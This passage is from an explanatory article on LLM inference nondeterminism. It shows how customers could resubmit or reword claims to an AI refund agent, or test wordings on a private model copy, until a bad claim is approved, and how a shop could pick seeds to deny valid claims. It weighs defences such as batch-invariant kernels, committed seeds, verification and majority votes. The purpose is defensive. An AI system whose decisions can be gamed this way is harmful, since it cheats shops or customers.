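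The lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, where the noise has no effect, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab replaced the batch-dependent calculations with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

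A change in the text matters to shoppers only if it also changes the decision. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school math problems to two models at three levels of server load, again at temperature zero. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the text for 790 problems but the final answer for only 33, or 2.5%. With Llama-3.1-70B, it changed 16 answers. A refund agent acts by calling a function, and in *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that the batch's makeup changed the function call for two of 188 requests.

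If 2% of refused claims could flip this way, shopping would raise a bad claim's chance of approval from 5% to about 7%. That is far below 95%, so even an imperfect seed would prevent most of the gain from resending an identical claim. Borderline refund claims may flip more often than math problems, though, because rounding matters only when two options are nearly tied.

Qi and colleagues got different answers on one type of chip even without batching, until they switched off a standard component. At the 280th token, a score had dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to put another token first.

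### What repeatable answers cost

The first fixes slowed servers. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a batch of answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 with the new calculations, or 42 after some tuning. Later that month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% with its own version, which it recommended mainly for debugging. The slower calculations also affected everyone on the server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when eleven requests ran together and only one needed a repeatable answer, the server's output fell by 56%.

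Later systems keep the fast calculations and control what goes into them. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each incoming prompt alone, then writes the answers in batches padded to a constant size. Its server produced 15% to 324% more output than one using the slower calculations. *CoRun* also ties the random numbers to the request, because a request that moved to a different place in the batch would otherwise get another request's random numbers.

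Two papers from November 2026 reduced the overhead further. Qi and colleagues protect only selected requests, which would suit a shop that needs protection for refund decisions but not for questions about opening hours. Their faster version added less than 1% to the response time of a standard setup. Their stated guarantee covers temperature zero, but they explain that tying the random numbers to the request would extend it to seeded sampling.

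Xin and colleagues tested seeded sampling and found that all 512 answers stayed identical when they changed the other requests in the batch, though the server produced 8% to 16% less than normal. That slowdown would add less than a cent to the earlier estimate of 3.8 cents per decision. The researchers also found that seeded answers in SGLang's own repeatable mode changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used different sampling settings.

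These guarantees hold only while the model, the chips and the software settings stay the same. An upgrade gives every case a new random draw, so a customer can wait for an upgrade and resubmit. Stored answers stay the same after an upgrade, which is a strong reason to prefer them.

### Sticky noise and reworded questions

The same problem arose decades ago in statistical databases. A hospital might let researchers count patients with some condition, but add random noise to each count so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. If the hospital added new noise each time a researcher repeated a question, the researcher could ask it a thousand times and average out the noise.

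Dorothy Denning proposed a remedy in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980). The database computes each answer from a random sample of the matching records, and the query determines the sample, so repeating a query produces the same sample and the same error.

Diffix, a commercial system from the 2010s, called its version "sticky noise". It added noise for each condition in a question, such as "age = 34". In simplified form, the seed was

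seed = hash(column ‖ value ‖ secret)

A second layer of noise also depended on which people matched. Repeating a question therefore revealed nothing new, but adding a condition that didn't change who matched, such as excluding people aged 200, drew some new noise. *When the Signal Is in the Noise* (Gadotti et al., 2019) showed that an attacker could compare the answers to such questions and infer private facts about most people in real datasets with over 90% accuracy.

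A refund agent has the same weakness. If the system treats K wordings of a bad claim as different, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^K

That is the same as for K tries with no defense. A seed based on the order number prevents this for an agent that decides in one word, but not for one that reasons first.

The shop can limit the damage by keeping the customer's wording away from the decision. Its software could give the model only the item, the purchase date and a reason chosen from a list. It should also leave out anything that can change while the claim stays the same, such as the time of day or the name on the account. OpenAI's interface for building agents has an optional setting that regularly reminds the model of the current time, and that alone could change the model's reasoning. The drawback is that honest customers sometimes have a problem that isn't on the list.

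### When the shop shops for a seed

A shop that controls the random seed can also rerun a customer's claim until it gets the decision it wants. The agent refuses a good claim 10% of the time, so a dishonest shop that tried one seed after another would get a refusal after ten runs on average. At 3.8 cents per run, it would spend an average of 38 cents to avoid paying $60. The customer would see only the refusal, which would look like an ordinary answer.

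Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a system that prevents this by giving the customer a say in the seed. Sable produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular answer. It computes the seed as

seed = SHA256("seed" ‖ client's number ‖ model ‖ prompt ‖ settings)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and the formula identifies the model and the prompt by codes. The server can't choose the client's number, so it can't steer the draw. Sable also does all its arithmetic in whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't change the result, which removes the batching problem.

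But the formula helps shoppers. A customer can get a new draw by sending a new number or rewording the prompt, so sending sixty numbers gives sixty tries. Solberg points out that the server could also cheat, by refusing requests until a client's number gives a seed that suits it. Clients could count the refusals, or send their number only after the server has committed to answering.

The proofs are still awkward to use in a small dispute. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6 cents, takes up 135 megabytes, and takes at least 41 times as long to produce as the answer itself. Whoever checks it must also see the whole prompt, including the shop's private instructions to the agent. Repeated proofs gradually reveal the model's weights, so Sable in its current form suits only open-weight models.

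### One number per case

The shop and the customer could each contribute a number and make sure that neither can replace it. Cryptographers do this with commitments. One party sends the hash of a long random number, which fixes the number without revealing it. A design for the refund shop could work as follows:

1. At checkout, the shop creates a secret number for the order and sends the customer's device its hash.
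2. The device creates its own number and sends back only the hash. The shop signs a receipt that contains the order number and both hashes.
3. To make a claim, the customer reveals their number. The shop checks it against the receipt and accepts one claim for each item.
4. The server computes the seed from both numbers and the case key, runs the model and sends the answer.
5. After the claim period, the shop reveals its number, so the customer can recompute the seed.

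The customer can't get a second draw by sending a new number, because the new number wouldn't match the receipt. A new account doesn't help either, since the receipt is tied to the order. The shop can't try different seeds, because the customer already holds the hash of the shop's number.

The customer's number has to stay hidden from the shop until the customer makes a claim. If the shop saw it at checkout, it could compute the pass mark for that order and, if the mark was low, blame a technical error and ask for another number. The shop could still ignore a claim after seeing the number, so any claim left unanswered for three days should count as approved.

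However, the shop has to record that the customer has made a claim, or the customer could reword the claim and resubmit it with the same number. A shop that keeps that record could just as easily store its first answer, which would prevent shopping for a favorable decision at least as well. The advantage of this design is that customers can check that the shop didn't rig the draw, which matters more for a benefits or insurance claim than for a claim about a kettle. No company appears to use it for such decisions yet.

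### Checking an answer against its seed

Knowing the seed is useful only if someone can check that the answer follows from it. Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that needs less computation than Sable's proofs. A checker with a copy of the model feeds in the prompt and the answer, recreates the noise from the seed, and works out which token should have had the highest total at each step. If the server reported a different token, the checker measures how far that token's total falls below the highest. If a shop reported "deny" for order A in the earlier table, the gap would be 0.87.

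The check allows for small rounding differences. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and when a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. For two of the three models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed reliably.

A one-word decision is much too short to confirm which seed the server used. Most bad claims would get "deny" with either the right seed or a wrong one, so a matching output shows little. The check works better if the agent writes a few hundred words of reasoning and the shop hands them over. It also requires the model's weights, so customers of a shop that uses a closed model would have to rely on the model's owner, or an auditor with access, to do the check.

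Even a perfect match shows only that the seed produces the answer. A shop could try ten seeds, keep the one that led to a refusal, and still pass the check, unless it had committed to a seed beforehand.

### Taking a vote

The shop can also reduce the role of chance without controlling the seed, by going with the majority of five runs as in the earlier example. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least three approve is

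10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If the shop sets seeds, each run needs a different one, because five runs with the same seed would give the same vote five times.

| Approval chance in one run | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 73% |
| 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Unlike stored answers and seeds, the vote doesn't depend on recognizing a repeated claim. If the vote uses five runs per attempt, a customer who submits a bad claim sixty times from sixty new accounts has a 7% chance of getting it approved, compared with 95% if the agent runs once per attempt.

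A vote over five runs isn't enough to stop a determined customer with a script, because each try is worth 7 cents on average and costs one cent. With nine runs, a try is worth only a fifth of a cent, so the customer loses money from the start. This makes the vote the only defense discussed so far that could deter an anonymous shopper without charging anyone. Nine runs cost the shop about 35 cents per claim with Claude Opus 5.5, so someone who tried sixty times anyway would cost it about $21. If the customer's claim has a 10% chance of succeeding in each run, the shop needs thirteen runs to deter them.

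The vote fails when a wording pushes the approval chance above one half. A claim that wins 80% of single runs wins 98% of nine-run votes, because the vote strengthens the model's existing tendency. So the vote removes the benefit of asking often but helps a customer who finds the right wording. A customer with a private copy of the model can test as many wordings as they like and send the shop only the best one.
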